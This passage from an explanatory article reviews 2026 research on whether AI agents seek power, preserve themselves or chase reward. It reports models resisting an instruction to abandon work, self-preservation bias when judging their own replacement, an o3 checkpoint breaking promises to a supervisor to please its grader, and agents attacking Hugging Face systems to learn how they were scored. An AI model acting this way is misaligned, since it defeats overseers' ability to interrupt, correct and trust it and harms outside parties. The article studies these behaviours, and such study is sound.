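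Azarm and colleagues also sent the models a security alert that told them to abandon their work. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected it 60 to 70 per cent of the time and GPT-5.2 about 40 per cent, even though it contained the correct code. Claude argued that the alert was a trick, because it had arrived as a user message. These refusals could reflect resistance to interruption or excessive caution about security, and the researchers did not count them in the power-seeking score.

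*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model favours whichever system it is asked to represent. The model compares two systems using the same performance figures, once as the deployed system facing replacement and once as the proposed replacement. If it recommends keeping the deployed system in the first role and replacing it in the second, its role has changed its judgement. A consistent preference for either system cannot explain this reversal, but the model may be arguing on behalf of the character it was asked to play. The bias was strongest when the replacement was less than 2 per cent better.

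*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), the most recent review, considers two studies of self-preservation, one of which tested 16 models in acute crisis scenarios. It finds weak evidence for it, but notes that both studies used artificial crises and drew explicit attention to the model's goals. In the study of 16 models, harmful action was also the only way for a model to preserve its goal. The review concludes that researchers can't yet separate instrumental self-preservation from simpler reactions to the scenario.

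*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* calculates a form of empowerment as a measure of capability. It tests the method in text versions of a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the researchers could also calculate the value directly. The estimates tracked the true values with rank correlations between 0.80 and 0.94. In web browsing and other tool-use tasks, agents with higher estimated empowerment tended to perform better. But the researchers had told the agents what to achieve, so a high value could come from competent work on an assigned goal and is not evidence that the agent wanted control.

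### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A language model may have learned to do what its developers want or what earns a high score. These two goals usually lead to the same behaviour, just as reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing the model's beliefs about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers.

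Researchers further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

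Højmark and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. The earlier version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 24 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the later version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

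Comparisons on neutral matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code, support this interpretation. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, developers and a fictional European law as training progressed. Its preferences changed comparatively little when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other. The researchers also trained models to please a known authority, and the method correctly identified that authority in a set of short coding tasks.

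Neither empowerment nor POWER under independent rewards could have predicted the difference between the two copies, because both had the same tools and could reach the same outcomes. They differed in their beliefs about which outcome would score well. Predicting their choices with POWER would require putting the grader's supposed preferences into the reward distribution and knowing that the model cared about the grader.

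The result covers only coding tasks and unfinished versions of one model, so it doesn't show that every model trained this way has such a goal. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model might pursue a high score for its own sake or to protect some other aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. Their test can't distinguish between these two motives.

### A motive behind power-like behaviour

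In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI systems, judged in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents were mainly trying to understand how they were being scored. METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour.

Such a motive fits a goal related to reward. Information about the scorer is useful to an agent that wants a high score, and much less useful to one that only wants to do the assigned work properly. But the evidence is indirect, because an agent might also want a high score as a means to something else. The investigation also didn't cover training, so METR's finding can't show whether the agents had a general goal of getting high scores or had learned a habit that controlled their behavior in this evaluation.

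Access to another company's systems increases what an agent can do, so both POWER and empowerment would usually count it as a gain. If instrumental convergence is true, agents with many different goals will seek such access, so seeking it reveals little about which goal an agent has. Someone who saw only that the agents had gained access might therefore have been wrong to conclude that they wanted power.

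An observer might think there is a 60 per cent chance that an agent wants a high score, a 30 per cent chance that it wants to finish its task and a 10 per cent chance that it wants control for its own sake. If the agent would seek extra access 80 per cent of the time under each of these goals, seeing it do so gives the observer no reason to change those probabilities.

A better test would check what the agent does after the work is finished and scoring has ended. Suppose an agent whose goal is control would still seek access 80 per cent of the time, and an agent with either of the other goals only 10 per cent of the time. If the agent still seeks access, the probability that its goal is control rises from 0.1 to 0.47. Even then, the observer would have to rule out that the agent had learned to seek access for its own sake, since the agent in the maze kept collecting keys that gave it no control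 over anything.
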